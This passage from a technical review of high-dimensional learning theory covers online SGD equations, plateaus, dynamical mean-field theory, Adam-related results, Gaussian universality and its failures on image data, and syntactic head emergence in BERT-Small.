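Taking the inner product with $w_\star$ shows that $m$ changes by $\frac{\eta}{d}(y-z)z_\star$. Squaring the new weights shows that $q$ changes by $\frac{2\eta}{d}(y-z)z+\frac{\eta^2}{d}(y-z)^2$, up to a factor $\|x\|^2/d\approx1$ in the last term. Over $d$ steps these small changes add up to order one, while their random parts largely cancel. With $t$ equal to the number of steps divided by $d$, the limit is

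$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\eta\,(\rho-m),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2\eta\,(m-q)+\eta^2(\rho-2m+q+\Delta).$$

The test error $\mathcal E=\rho-2m+q$ then obeys an equation of its own:

$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{dt}=-\eta(2-\eta)\,\mathcal E+\eta^2\Delta .$$

With noiseless labels, $\rho=1$, $\eta=1$ and weights that start at zero, the error is $e^{-t}$. It is 0.61 after $d/2$ examples and 0.37 after $d$ examples, while the shortest weight vector that fits the same examples has errors of 0.50 and zero, respectively. Using each example only once therefore wastes information. With noisy labels, a constant learning rate leaves an error of $\eta\Delta/(2-\eta)$ however long training lasts.

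For another loss, $-\partial_z\ell$ replaces the residual in the averages with $z_\star$ and $z$. The pair $(z_\star,z)$ is still Gaussian with covariances $\rho$, $m$ and $q$, so the equations remain closed. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) derives the one-unit equations from the same increments. The method goes back to 1995 work on two-layer networks by Biehl and Schwarze and by Saad and Solla. *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019) follows that work in its derivation. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* proves that the overlaps follow such equations, with an error constant that depends on the length of training but not on the dimension. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) extends the equations to Cui's sequence models,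 including attention with a few heads, and reports excellent agreement with simulations at moderate dimension.

### Why training pauses on plateaus

Suppose the teacher outputs $z_\star^2$, the student outputs $z^2$, and the loss is $\frac14(z_\star^2-z^2)^2$. For a small learning rate and $\rho=1$, the equations are

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=3\eta\,m\,(1-q),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2\eta\,(q+2m^2-3q^2).$$

At a random start, the overlap $m$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. Training first changes the student's length until $q\approx\frac13$, which brings the test error to $\frac23$. The error then stays at this plateau while $m$ grows as $e^{2\eta t}$ but is still too small to affect the error visibly. Once $m$ is no longer small, the error falls quickly to zero. Each hundredfold increase in $d$ makes the starting overlap ten times smaller and lengthens the plateau by $\ln(10)/(2\eta)\approx1.15/\eta$.

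If $d$ goes to infinity first, $m$ starts at exactly zero and never grows. Predicting how long a plateau lasts therefore requires starting the limiting equations from the initial overlap at finite $d$. Two-layer students have similar plateaus when their hidden units are nearly interchangeable, because small differences between units have to grow before the units can specialize.

With many features, the error can go through a series of plateaus and drops during training. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) shows that these plateaus and drops merge into a smooth curve, similar to an empirical scaling law, when the strengths of the teacher's units fall off quickly enough as a power law.

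### One curvature, two thresholds

This exponential growth connects training time to the sample thresholds of ERM. Catteau and colleagues prove the connection for the first feature that their attention heads learn when the task's coefficients are Gaussian. Let $\bar m$ be the overlap in the direction along which the expected loss falls fastest from zero overlap. For small $\bar m$, the expected loss is a constant minus $\frac12C\bar m^2$, where $C$ is the curvature.

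Under online gradient flow, the small-step limit of online SGD, $\bar m$ grows as $e^{Ct}$. Its starting value is of order $\sigma_0/\sqrt d$ for initial weights of standard deviation $\sigma_0$, so specialization takes a time of about $\frac1C\ln(\sqrt d/\sigma_0)$. For ERM with a strong penalty, the training loss per dimension is, up to a constant,

$$\frac12(\lambda-\alpha C)\,\bar m^2 .$$

Zero overlap stops being a minimum at a sample complexity of $\alpha=\lambda/C$. Dividing the time by $\ln(\sqrt d/\sigma_0)$ and the sample complexity by $\lambda$ makes both thresholds equal to $1/C$.

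The result requires taking $d\to\infty$ and then $\sigma_0\to0$ for the training time, and taking $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ to infinity at a fixed ratio for ERM. In the ERM limit, the student does not fit noise. Catteau and colleagues expect the two values to differ at finite $\lambda$ or with actual SGD steps, but they still expect the same instability to cause both transitions.

The comparison of the two transitions used $d=5{,}000$ and $\lambda=3$, with two heads, five tokens, one feature of variance 8 and $\sigma_0=0.001$. Expanding the loss for these values gives $C=0.384$, which puts the sample threshold near $\alpha=7.8$ and the specialization time near 29. Specialization occurred close to the predicted rescaled value in ten gradient-flow runs and in ERM solutions averaged over five datasets. The comparison did not include Adam.

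### Why repeated examples leave a memory

When training reuses a dataset, a single step makes the weights depend on the inputs. *Decoupled Descent* (Lovig, 2026) illustrates this with a linear student whose labels are all zero. With $n=2d$, $\eta=\frac14$ and random starting weights with $q=1$, one gradient step reduces the test error from 1 to 0.375 and the training error from 1 to 0.1875, which is half the test error. Every later step adds to the weights' dependence on the inputs.

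Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) keeps track of this dependence with functions of two times. The correlation function $q(t,s)=w(t)\cdot w(s)/d$ compares the weights at different times. The response function $R(t,s)$ measures how much a brief force on a weight at time $s$ moves it at time $t$. Take gradient flow on the regularized loss, and let $g(s)=-\partial_z\ell(y,r(s))$ be the force from one training example when the student's output on it is $r(s)$. Then

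$$r(t)=\omega(t)+\int_0^t R(t,s)\,g(s)\,ds .$$

As before, $\omega(t)$ is the output without this example in the dataset. It is now a Gaussian process with covariance $q(t,s)$, and its covariance with $z_\star$ is $m(t)$. The integral adds up the lasting effects of the example's earlier forces. A typical weight obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\lambda w(t)-\int_0^t K(t,s)\,w(s)\,ds+\hat m(t)\,w_\star+u(t).$$

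The memory kernel $K$ describes how the training examples respond to the weight's earlier values. The Gaussian noise $u$ has covariance $\alpha\,\mathbb E[g(t)g(s)]$, and $\hat m(t)$ is the pull towards the teacher. The two equations depend on each other because the trajectories of $r$ determine $K$, $\hat m$ and the noise, while the trajectories of $w$ determine $q(t,s)$, $R$ and $m$.

If training converges and the influence of early steps fades, the total response $\int R$ becomes $V$, so the output satisfies $r=\omega+Vg$, the zero-derivative condition of the proximal problem. Similarly, the total memory $\int K$ becomes $\hat V$, and the weight equation gives $w=V(\hat m w_\star+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi)$. The six fixed-point equations are thus a possible long-time limit of DMFT. For a non-convex loss, the output may instead converge to a local minimum of the proximal problem, or the memory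 may never fade.

Solving DMFT numerically is much harder than finding a fixed point. With 1,000 time steps, each two-time function has about half a million entries, and a Monte Carlo estimate requires sampling whole trajectories instead of single Gaussian numbers.

### Ridge regression in time

The squared loss makes the equations solvable with a Laplace transform, whose variable $p$ is roughly the inverse of time:

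$$\hat R(p)=\frac{1}{p+\lambda+\hat K(p)},\qquad \hat K(p)=\frac{\alpha}{1+\hat R(p)} .$$

These are the ridge equations for $V$ and $\hat V$ with $\lambda+p$ in place of $\lambda$. Stopping at time $t$ therefore has an effect similar to adding a penalty of order $1/t$.

The earlier ridge example had $\alpha=1$ and $\Delta=\frac12$, and reached its lowest error of 0.50 at $\lambda=\frac12$. Without a penalty, gradient flow from zero weights gives the following errors, which also follow from averaging over the Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalues:

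| Time | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.1 |

Early stopping gives the student nearly as low a test error as the best penalty does, while training to convergence gives a much higher error. An equation that describes only the final minimizer would not predict the student's low error at $t=1.25$.

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, solve the corresponding equations for features whose variances follow a power law, with optional noise in the training dynamics. The test error is half of a correlation function evaluated at equal times. In the theory, the student learns strong features first, and the memory term slows learning. The simulated trajectories of individual features agree with the predictions.

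### What the proofs cover

Mignacco and colleagues derived DMFT equations in 2020 for SGD on mixtures of Gaussian clusters. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) lists this application of DMFT among the main approaches to high-dimensional training. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari proved the DMFT equations for gradient flow in 2021. Their theorem assumes independent sub-Gaussian input components, a loss with bounded second and third derivatives, and a fixed ratio $n/d$, according to Montanari's lecture slides, *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning* (2025). It covers any fixed time interval and describes the distribution of whole weight trajectories as well as the overlaps.

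Computers train networks in discrete steps, and Cédric Gerbelot and colleagues gave a proof for this case in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022). Their proof covers a family of first-order methods and uses the conditioning technique from the AMP proofs. Their equations agree with a discretization of the physicists' DMFT.

These theories fix the training time before sending $d$ to infinity, so they don't cover plateaus whose length grows with $d$, such as those where Barbier and colleagues' perceptrons stall. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) notes that the theories cover essentially a constant number of steps when $n$ is proportional to $d$. With much more data, the noise in the theory vanishes and the weights follow a deterministic path, which allows predictions over longer training times.

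### Networks with several layers

*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) proves state-evolution equations for full-batch gradient descent in networks of any fixed depth and width. The teacher applies an unknown function to a single projection of the input. At each step, the first-layer weights have Gaussian fluctuations, while the weights of deeper layers concentrate around deterministic values. The training and test errors can then be computed from low-dimensional Gaussian averages. Because the theory follows the iterates themselves, it applies even if gradient descent does not find a global minimum.

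The theory also provides a way to estimate the test error from the training data alone, by evaluating a few extra formulas at each gradient step. The estimate does not require knowing the teacher or training to convergence, and it could be used to decide when to stop training. The guarantee assumes independent sub-Gaussian input components and plain gradient descent, although Han and Imaizumi expect it to extend straightforwardly to mini-batches whose size is proportional to that of the dataset.

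Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani used DMFT in 2025 to ask when a wide two-layer network overfits. They take the width to infinity after $n$ and $d$, with a fixed number of examples per weight. If the output weights start at order one, training has two stages:

- At times of order one, the student aligns with the teacher's direction, and its training and test errors stay close together.
- At times of order the width, the output weights grow, the training error falls towards zero and the test error rises. The alignment with the teacher disappears.

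The equations for the full curves approximate the network's errors on the training set by a Gaussian process with the same mean and covariance. Separate theorems support the theory of the early stage without this approximation, and Montanari compares the theory with SGD runs at widths from 32 to 512 in his slides.

### Attention with a large matrix

Even online SGD is difficult to describe when the attention matrices have high rank. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, show that the expected loss depends on finitely many traces, such as $\mathrm{Tr}(SS_\star)/d$. But when training updates $W$, where $S=WW^\top$, the rate of change of this trace involves $\mathrm{Tr}(SSS_\star)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(SS_\star S_\star)$. Their rates of change involve traces of products of four matrices, and the exact equations continue in an infinite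 hierarchy. Xu and colleagues prove that setting all products above some length to zero causes an error that shrinks exponentially with that length.

They tested the truncated equations with two tokens, softmax attention and $d=400$. Longer truncations followed the SGD trajectories more closely. The runs used a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 512 fresh examples and no weight decay. The theorem assumes one example per step, strong enough weight decay and a learning rate of order $1/(d\ln d)$ at most, which is about 0.0004 for $d=400$. The agreement therefore suggests that the equations also hold outside the conditions the theorem assumes.

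The choice of trainable matrix affects whether the student learns. Training $S$ directly can leave it with no useful overlap with the teacher. Training $W$ gives $S$ a positive trace from the start, which generates overlap with the teacher. Under mild conditions, the student then reaches a non-zero overlap after on the order of $d^2\ln d$ examples. In simulations with single-token inputs, both methods learned a teacher with a linear activation, but only training through $W$ learned teachers with second- or third-degree activations on the time scale shown. For separate query and key matrices, $S=UV^\top$, the average score adjusts quickly while the overlaps change slowly. The student learns on the same sample scale only if the fast adjustment breaks the symmetry that hides the teacher.

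### Changing the update to remove the memory

Instead of tracking the memory, Lovig cancels it. In the basic version of decoupled descent, a linear student with learning rate $\eta$ uses the updates

$$\omega_\mu^t=\frac{x_\mu\cdot w^t}{\sqrt d}-\eta\sum_{s<t}g_\mu^s,\qquad w^{t+1}=w^t+\eta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_\mu g_\mu^t x_\mu+\hat V^t w^t\right).$$

These are the two AMP corrections, adapted to gradient steps. Because a gradient step adds to the existing weights, the correction to the output subtracts the contributions the example made at all earlier steps, not only the latest. As in AMP, the corrected outputs $\omega_\mu^t$ behave like outputs on fresh inputs, so the training error computed from them converges to the test error at every fixed step. We can then use all the data for both training and validation.

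Keeping the two errors equal does not guarantee that they fall. In the example with zero labels, the corrected step raises both errors from 1 to 1.125, whereas ordinary gradient descent reduces the test error to 0.375. Lovig's general version can also shrink the weights at each step, and an appendix describes how to choose updates that reduce the test error. Decoupled descent is therefore a different training method rather than a faster way to find the ERM minimizer.

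The proof covers inputs from finitely many Gaussian clusters, a fixed number of hidden units, and smooth, bounded update functions. On an XOR classification task that fits these assumptions closely, decoupled descent reached a lower test error than gradient descent. On image features from a pretrained network, its training and test errors no longer matched exactly, but the gap between them was smaller than with gradient descent.

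### How much of this applies to Adam

The closest proved result is for signSGD, which replaces every gradient component with its sign. Adam's first step has this form too, apart from $\epsilon$. Xiao, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Exact risk curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions*, analyse linear regression with fresh examples. For uncorrelated inputs, noiseless labels and steps of size $\eta/\sqrt d$ per weight, their equation for the test error becomes

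$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{dt}=-\frac{4\eta}{\pi}\sqrt{\mathcal E}+\eta^2 .$$

The error stops falling at $(\pi\eta/4)^2$, which is 0.006 for $\eta=0.1$. Ordinary online SGD would reach zero on the same problem, because its steps shrink as the residuals do. The general equation also includes correlated inputs and label noise. It separates the effect of the sign into a changed learning rate, a weaker influence of large label errors, a rescaling of each coordinate and a change in the gradient noise.

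Xiao and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks slightly more slowly than $d^{-1/6}$, but their simulations already follow the equation closely at $d=500$. For Adam, they only conjecture the limiting equations.

In *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) isolate another part of adaptive methods by dividing the whole gradient by its length, so every step has the same size. As the gradient shrinks, the effective learning rate grows and training accelerates. If the loss of ordinary SGD falls as $t^{-1/2}$, the loss of the normalized version falls as $t^{-2}$, until the growing learning rate makes the steepest direction unstable or another limit is reached. Simulations agree with their DMFT in a random-feature model. But Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which also changes the direction of the step.

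Other theorems cover Adam itself, but not in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow together. *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (2026) describes fluctuations as the step size shrinks at fixed dimension. *Watch Your Step* (2026) shows that Adam on homogeneous networks follows momentum gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of each weight late in training, under conditions on the learning-rate schedule.

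Huffman and Cohen (2026), in *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, take a limit with a similar name to DMFT but a different meaning. The number of neurons goes to infinity while the number of parameters per neuron stays fixed. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the rates at which Adam updates its averages of the gradient and its square, the distribution of neurons converges to the set of equilibria when

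$$\rho_2\le4\rho_1\left(1+\frac{\epsilon}{K^2}\right),$$

where $K$ now bounds the gradient components and $\epsilon$ stands inside the square root. Adam's default settings correspond to $\rho_2/\rho_1=0.01$, well within this range. The theorem concerns convergence and contains no sample complexity, so it cannot supply the test error of a student trained on $n=\alpha d$ examples.

None of these works derives the path of full-batch Adam on a fixed dataset and compares it with measured test errors. Such a derivation is plausible because each Adam step applies the same function to every weight's own gradient history, and state-evolution proofs for first-order methods can handle coordinatewise operations of this kind. The equations would need to include correlations between gradients at different times. Solving them would show whether Adam's stalls at the universal error follow from the high-dimensional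 dynamics.

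## Gaussian data and real data

The predictions so far assume Gaussian inputs. Pixels are not Gaussian, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Even so, equations derived for Gaussian inputs have predicted the test errors of some student networks trained on images, and several of the ways these equations fail are now well understood.

### Why the distribution of the inputs often doesn't matter

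A single-unit student's loss depends on an input only through the outputs $z$ and $z_\star$, each a sum of $d$ terms. If the terms are weakly dependent and none dominates, each sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, whatever the distribution of a single component. Then only the mean and covariance of the inputs matter.

This argument works for fresh inputs, but Saeed and Montanari (2022) point out in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* that it does not explain why the two training problems should give weights with the same statistics. On the training inputs, the student's outputs have passed through the proximal map, so they are usually not Gaussian even when the inputs are. A proof has to compare the two problems directly.

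An early result of this kind is *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020), by Sebastian Goldt and colleagues. It contains a central limit theorem for the outputs of a student whose inputs come from a fixed one-layer network, but the student's weights must be independent of those inputs. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved the equivalence for trained weights. Their student receives nonlinear features $a_j$ of a Gaussian vector $x$, and they compare it with a student that receives Gaussian features $b_j$:

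$$a_j=\sigma(f_j\cdot x),\qquad b_j=\mu_1\,f_j\cdot x+\mu_2\,\zeta_j .$$

The $f_j$ are random vectors of length about 1, and the $\zeta_j$ are independent Gaussian noise. The nonlinear part of the activation thus acts like noise unrelated to the input. For $\sigma=\tanh$, the constants are $\mu_1\approx0.61$ and $\mu_2\approx0.17$.

Hu and Lu prove that both students have the same limiting training error and, under an extra differentiability condition, the same limiting test error. They assume a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty, an odd activation, and vectors $f_j$ drawn independently of the data. In their simulations with $d=200$ and $n=600$, the two students' errors were already very close, including in a case with ReLU, which the theorem does not cover because ReLU is not odd.

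### A theorem that allows non-convex losses

Saeed and Montanari replace convexity with a condition on the weights. They call a set of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if the output on a fresh input becomes Gaussian in the limit, uniformly over the set. For inputs with independent components, one such set contains the vectors whose largest weight is a vanishing fraction of the vector's length.

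The theorem has four main conditions:

- The ratio $n/d$ stays between two positive constants.
- The allowed student weights, and the teacher's weights, lie in a bounded part of a domain of Gaussianity.
- The outputs have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that large values are no more likely than for some Gaussian.
- The loss and penalty satisfy mild continuity and growth conditions.

The minimum regularized training loss then converges to a given value if and only if it converges to the same value for Gaussian inputs with matching mean and covariance. The proof interpolates between the two distributions with the inputs $\sin(t)\,x+\cos(t)\,g$, where $g$ is Gaussian, and bounds the total change in the minimum.

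Equal training losses do not guarantee equal test errors. To compare the test errors, Saeed and Montanari add $s$ times the test error to the training loss. The derivative of the new minimum with respect to $s$ at $s=0$ is the test error of the trained student. The two test errors therefore agree if the Gaussian problem's minimum converges to a differentiable function of $s$. A convex loss with a strongly convex penalty also suffices, provided that the Gaussian problem's training loss and test error converge.

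### Predictions for image datasets

Bruno Loureiro and colleagues applied the Gaussian equations to real images in 2021, in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*. A fixed feature map turns each image into $d$ numbers, and the student is linear in these features. If $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_d$ are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, the response becomes

$$V=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\omega_i}{\lambda+\hat V\omega_i},$$

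which is the earlier formula when every $\omega_i$ is 1. The equations for $m$ and $q$ change in a similar way.

Loureiro and colleagues measured the covariance on all 70,000 images of MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The true rule behind the labels is unknown, but it is not needed for ridge regression. Every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels gives the same prediction, which depends on the labels only through their mean square and their average product with each feature. The student was then trained on a subset of the same images. Because the theory's inputs were measured on much more data than the student was trained on, the comparison tests the Gaussian assumption rather than the ability to forecast a learning curve from a small sample.

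One task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with $\lambda=0.01$. The students used raw pixels, 1,953 random features, a wavelet-based transform, or the kernel that random features approach as their number grows. Averaged over ten runs, the errors follow the predicted curves, including the peak at the interpolation threshold. On Fashion-MNIST, the features came from a three-layer network at several stages of its training. Loureiro and colleagues call the agreement with the predictions remarkable. The predicted and measured errors separate when $n$ approaches the size of the full dataset. The theoretical student can then recover its teacher exactly, but the error on real images stays positive.

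The theory failed with a different error measure or loss. It mispredicted the fraction of images that the Fashion-MNIST students misclassified. It also failed for logistic regression trained to separate animals from other objects in greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, but it worked for logistic regression on artificial images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-10, with labels from another network. Ridge regression is less sensitive to whether the data are Gaussian because its squared errors depend on the data only through covariance matrices.

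In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) used real images but generated the labels with a random teacher. When they passed the images through a random feature map, the results of ridge and logistic regression on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged over 30 runs, matched the Gaussian predictions. Without the random features, the training error of ridge regression on CIFAR-10 still matched, but the test error clearly did not. Using a random teacher also makes agreement easier to achieve, because its labels are unrelated to the visual differences between classes.

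A more recent test restored the real labels. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, trained a classifier to separate the MNIST digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. Replacing the images with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance changed the performance substantially. Their corrected theory tracked the real results. It writes the output on a fresh image as

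$$\frac{\bar w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\tau z,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the trained weights over datasets, $z$ is a standard Gaussian number, and $\tau$ is the size of the fluctuations. The first term keeps the actual distribution of the images, so the output is Gaussian only if this term is. The derivation extends Gordon's inequality to non-Gaussian data by a conjecture, and it also assumes that the trained weights fluctuate like a Gaussian vector.

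### Four ways to fail

Suppose that in one direction the inputs form two equally large clusters at $+2$ and $-2$, each with unit variance. Only 6 percent of these inputs lie within 0.5 of the midpoint, compared with 18 percent for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If a classifier's boundary is at the midpoint, far fewer inputs are therefore ambiguous than under the Gaussian assumption.

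Pesce and colleagues varied the angle between the teacher and the cluster means at $d=500$ and $\alpha=1.2$. Even a small correlation between the teacher and the means moved the training error away from the prediction for a single Gaussian with identity covariance, while a theory with two Gaussians matched the simulations. For ridge regression, the mismatch arises because the identity covariance omits the variance that the clusters add along their means. A single Gaussian that includes this variance reproduces the two-cluster formula exactly. For logistic loss, the training error also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the clusters have the same covariance and the teacher is uncorrelated with their means, a single Gaussian is enough for both losses.

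**Heavy tails.** Suppose each input is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale. All components of an input share this scale, so adding them up does not average it out. If the scale makes the output follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, about 0.3 percent of outputs lie more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. The theorem of Saeed and Montanari excludes such inputs. With squared loss, a few very long inputs can also dominate the fit.

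**Weights along a non-Gaussian direction.** Saeed and Montanari give an example in which every input component is $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss is zero when the output is $\pm1$. A student that puts all its weight on one component has zero loss on every dataset. With Gaussian inputs and enough examples per weight, no student can reach zero loss.

The same problem can arise when no single input component dominates. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies random features when $n$ and the number of features both grow as $d^2$. With that much data, the student can learn the square of a single projection $G$ of the input, so its output contains a term proportional to $G^2-1$. This term has a skewed distribution however large $d$ is. In the paper's example at $d=50$, the Gaussian prediction was correct only when both the training loss and the test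 error were squared errors. By the same reasoning, the Gaussian replacement used earlier for the high-rank attention layer requires a teacher whose strength is spread over many eigenvectors.

**Features learned from the same data.** Hu and Lu's result requires the feature map to be independent of the training inputs. Suppose, for example, that a hidden unit has memorized the training set, so it outputs the correct label on training examples and a random label on new inputs. A last layer trained on the same examples will rely on this unit and have a low training error and a high test error. Equations that use one distribution for both training and test features cannot describe this. Pesce and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Jimmy Ba and colleagues in which Gaussian equivalence holds after a fixed number of training steps on the first layer but fails if the number of steps grows with the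 dimension. Learning features from the same data doesn't always make the predictions fail. The Fashion-MNIST features above came from a network trained on the full dataset, and the ridge predictions still matched.

### What Gaussian mixtures repair

*Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) shows that Gaussian mixtures can substitute for other clustered data in many learning tasks, including some with random features or images from generative networks.

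| Failure | Does a mixture repair it? |
|---|---|
| Clusters with different means or covariances | Yes, with one Gaussian per cluster |
| A random scale shared by all components | Yes, with a continuous range of variances |
| Weights along a non-Gaussian direction | Only if the model keeps that direction's distribution |
| Features learned from the same data | No, because training and test features differ |

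*High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (2023) uses the continuous mixture, and its equations cover a wide range of distributions, including ones with power-law tails. For a non-Gaussian direction, Wen and colleagues keep the actual distribution of the projection $G$ and treat the remaining features as Gaussian. They prove that this gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of losses and targets.

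One Gaussian per class is not always enough to predict the test error. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024), by Xiaoyi Mai and Zhenyu Liao, considers classes whose inputs are sums of independent factors, a few of which carry information about the label. The classifier gives these factors large weights, so its output depends on their individual distributions. More Gaussians per class would approximate those distributions better, but each one adds order parameters and averages to compute.

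### Syntactic heads in BERT-Small

Catteau and colleagues predicted that the heads in their solvable attention layer specialize once the dataset exceeds a critical size. They looked for this effect in a language model rather than putting measured covariances into the equations. They trained BERT-Small, a transformer with four layers of eight heads, to fill in masked words in text from books and Wikipedia.

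Catteau and colleagues trained five models from random weights at each of 21 dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They kept the masked positions fixed so that repeated passes over a dataset did not create new examples. Each run took 10,000 steps with AdamW and batches of 256 sequences, or about 2,560 passes over the smallest dataset and 43 over the largest. They evaluated each run at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

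To measure specialization, Catteau and colleagues used 1,000 newspaper sentences with known grammatical structure. Each word except the root depends on another word, its parent, as an article depends on its noun. For each attention head, they counted how often a word's strongest attention link pointed to its parent, and they reported the best head's score. This score rises sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. In the same range, the learning curves change abruptly and the five runs differ most from one another. On small datasets, the models overfit early and the syntactic heads do not appear. When they varied the learning rate by a factor of eight, with two runs per setting, the heads still emerged as the dataset grew.

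They call the comparison with the solvable model qualitative. The model predicts a threshold in $\alpha=n/d$, but nobody knows what should replace $d$ for BERT. Setting $d$ to the hidden dimension, 512, would put the experiments between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=117$, but BERT-Small has far more than 512 weights and each sequence supplies many masked words. The rise in the score is therefore evidence that dataset size can trigger specialization in a real transformer, but it doesn't test the model's numerical predictions.

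In the solvable model, heads learn features of unequal strength one after another as the dataset grows, but in BERT-Small the scores for the four most frequent grammatical relations rise at about the same dataset size. Catteau and colleagues did find successive steps in a transformer trained on artificial sequences, in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions. With more data, the trained transformer's predictions depended on more of these groups, starting with the most important.

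### The distance to practical networks

A practical network has no known teacher. Measured averages of the labels can replace the teacher in ridge regression. In classification, however, different teachers can reproduce the same labels but lead to different predictions. Loureiro and colleagues left open whether some choice of teacher would give the right learning curve.

In the image experiments, the feature map was fixed while the student trained, so the equations described only the last layer. In BERT-Small, all the layers train together, and each layer's inputs change as the layers below it learn from the same text. The theories described earlier for networks with several trained layers still assume random inputs and a simple or random teacher.

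The state-evolution equations are harder to compute for long sequences. For a single solvable layer with eight heads and 128 tokens, they would require averages over 1,024 Gaussian variables, and each draw would require a minimization over 1,024 numbers. The equations also assume that different tokens are nearly orthogonal. Long passages of text often violate this assumption because they repeat words, and the copies of a word enter the network with nearly the same vector.
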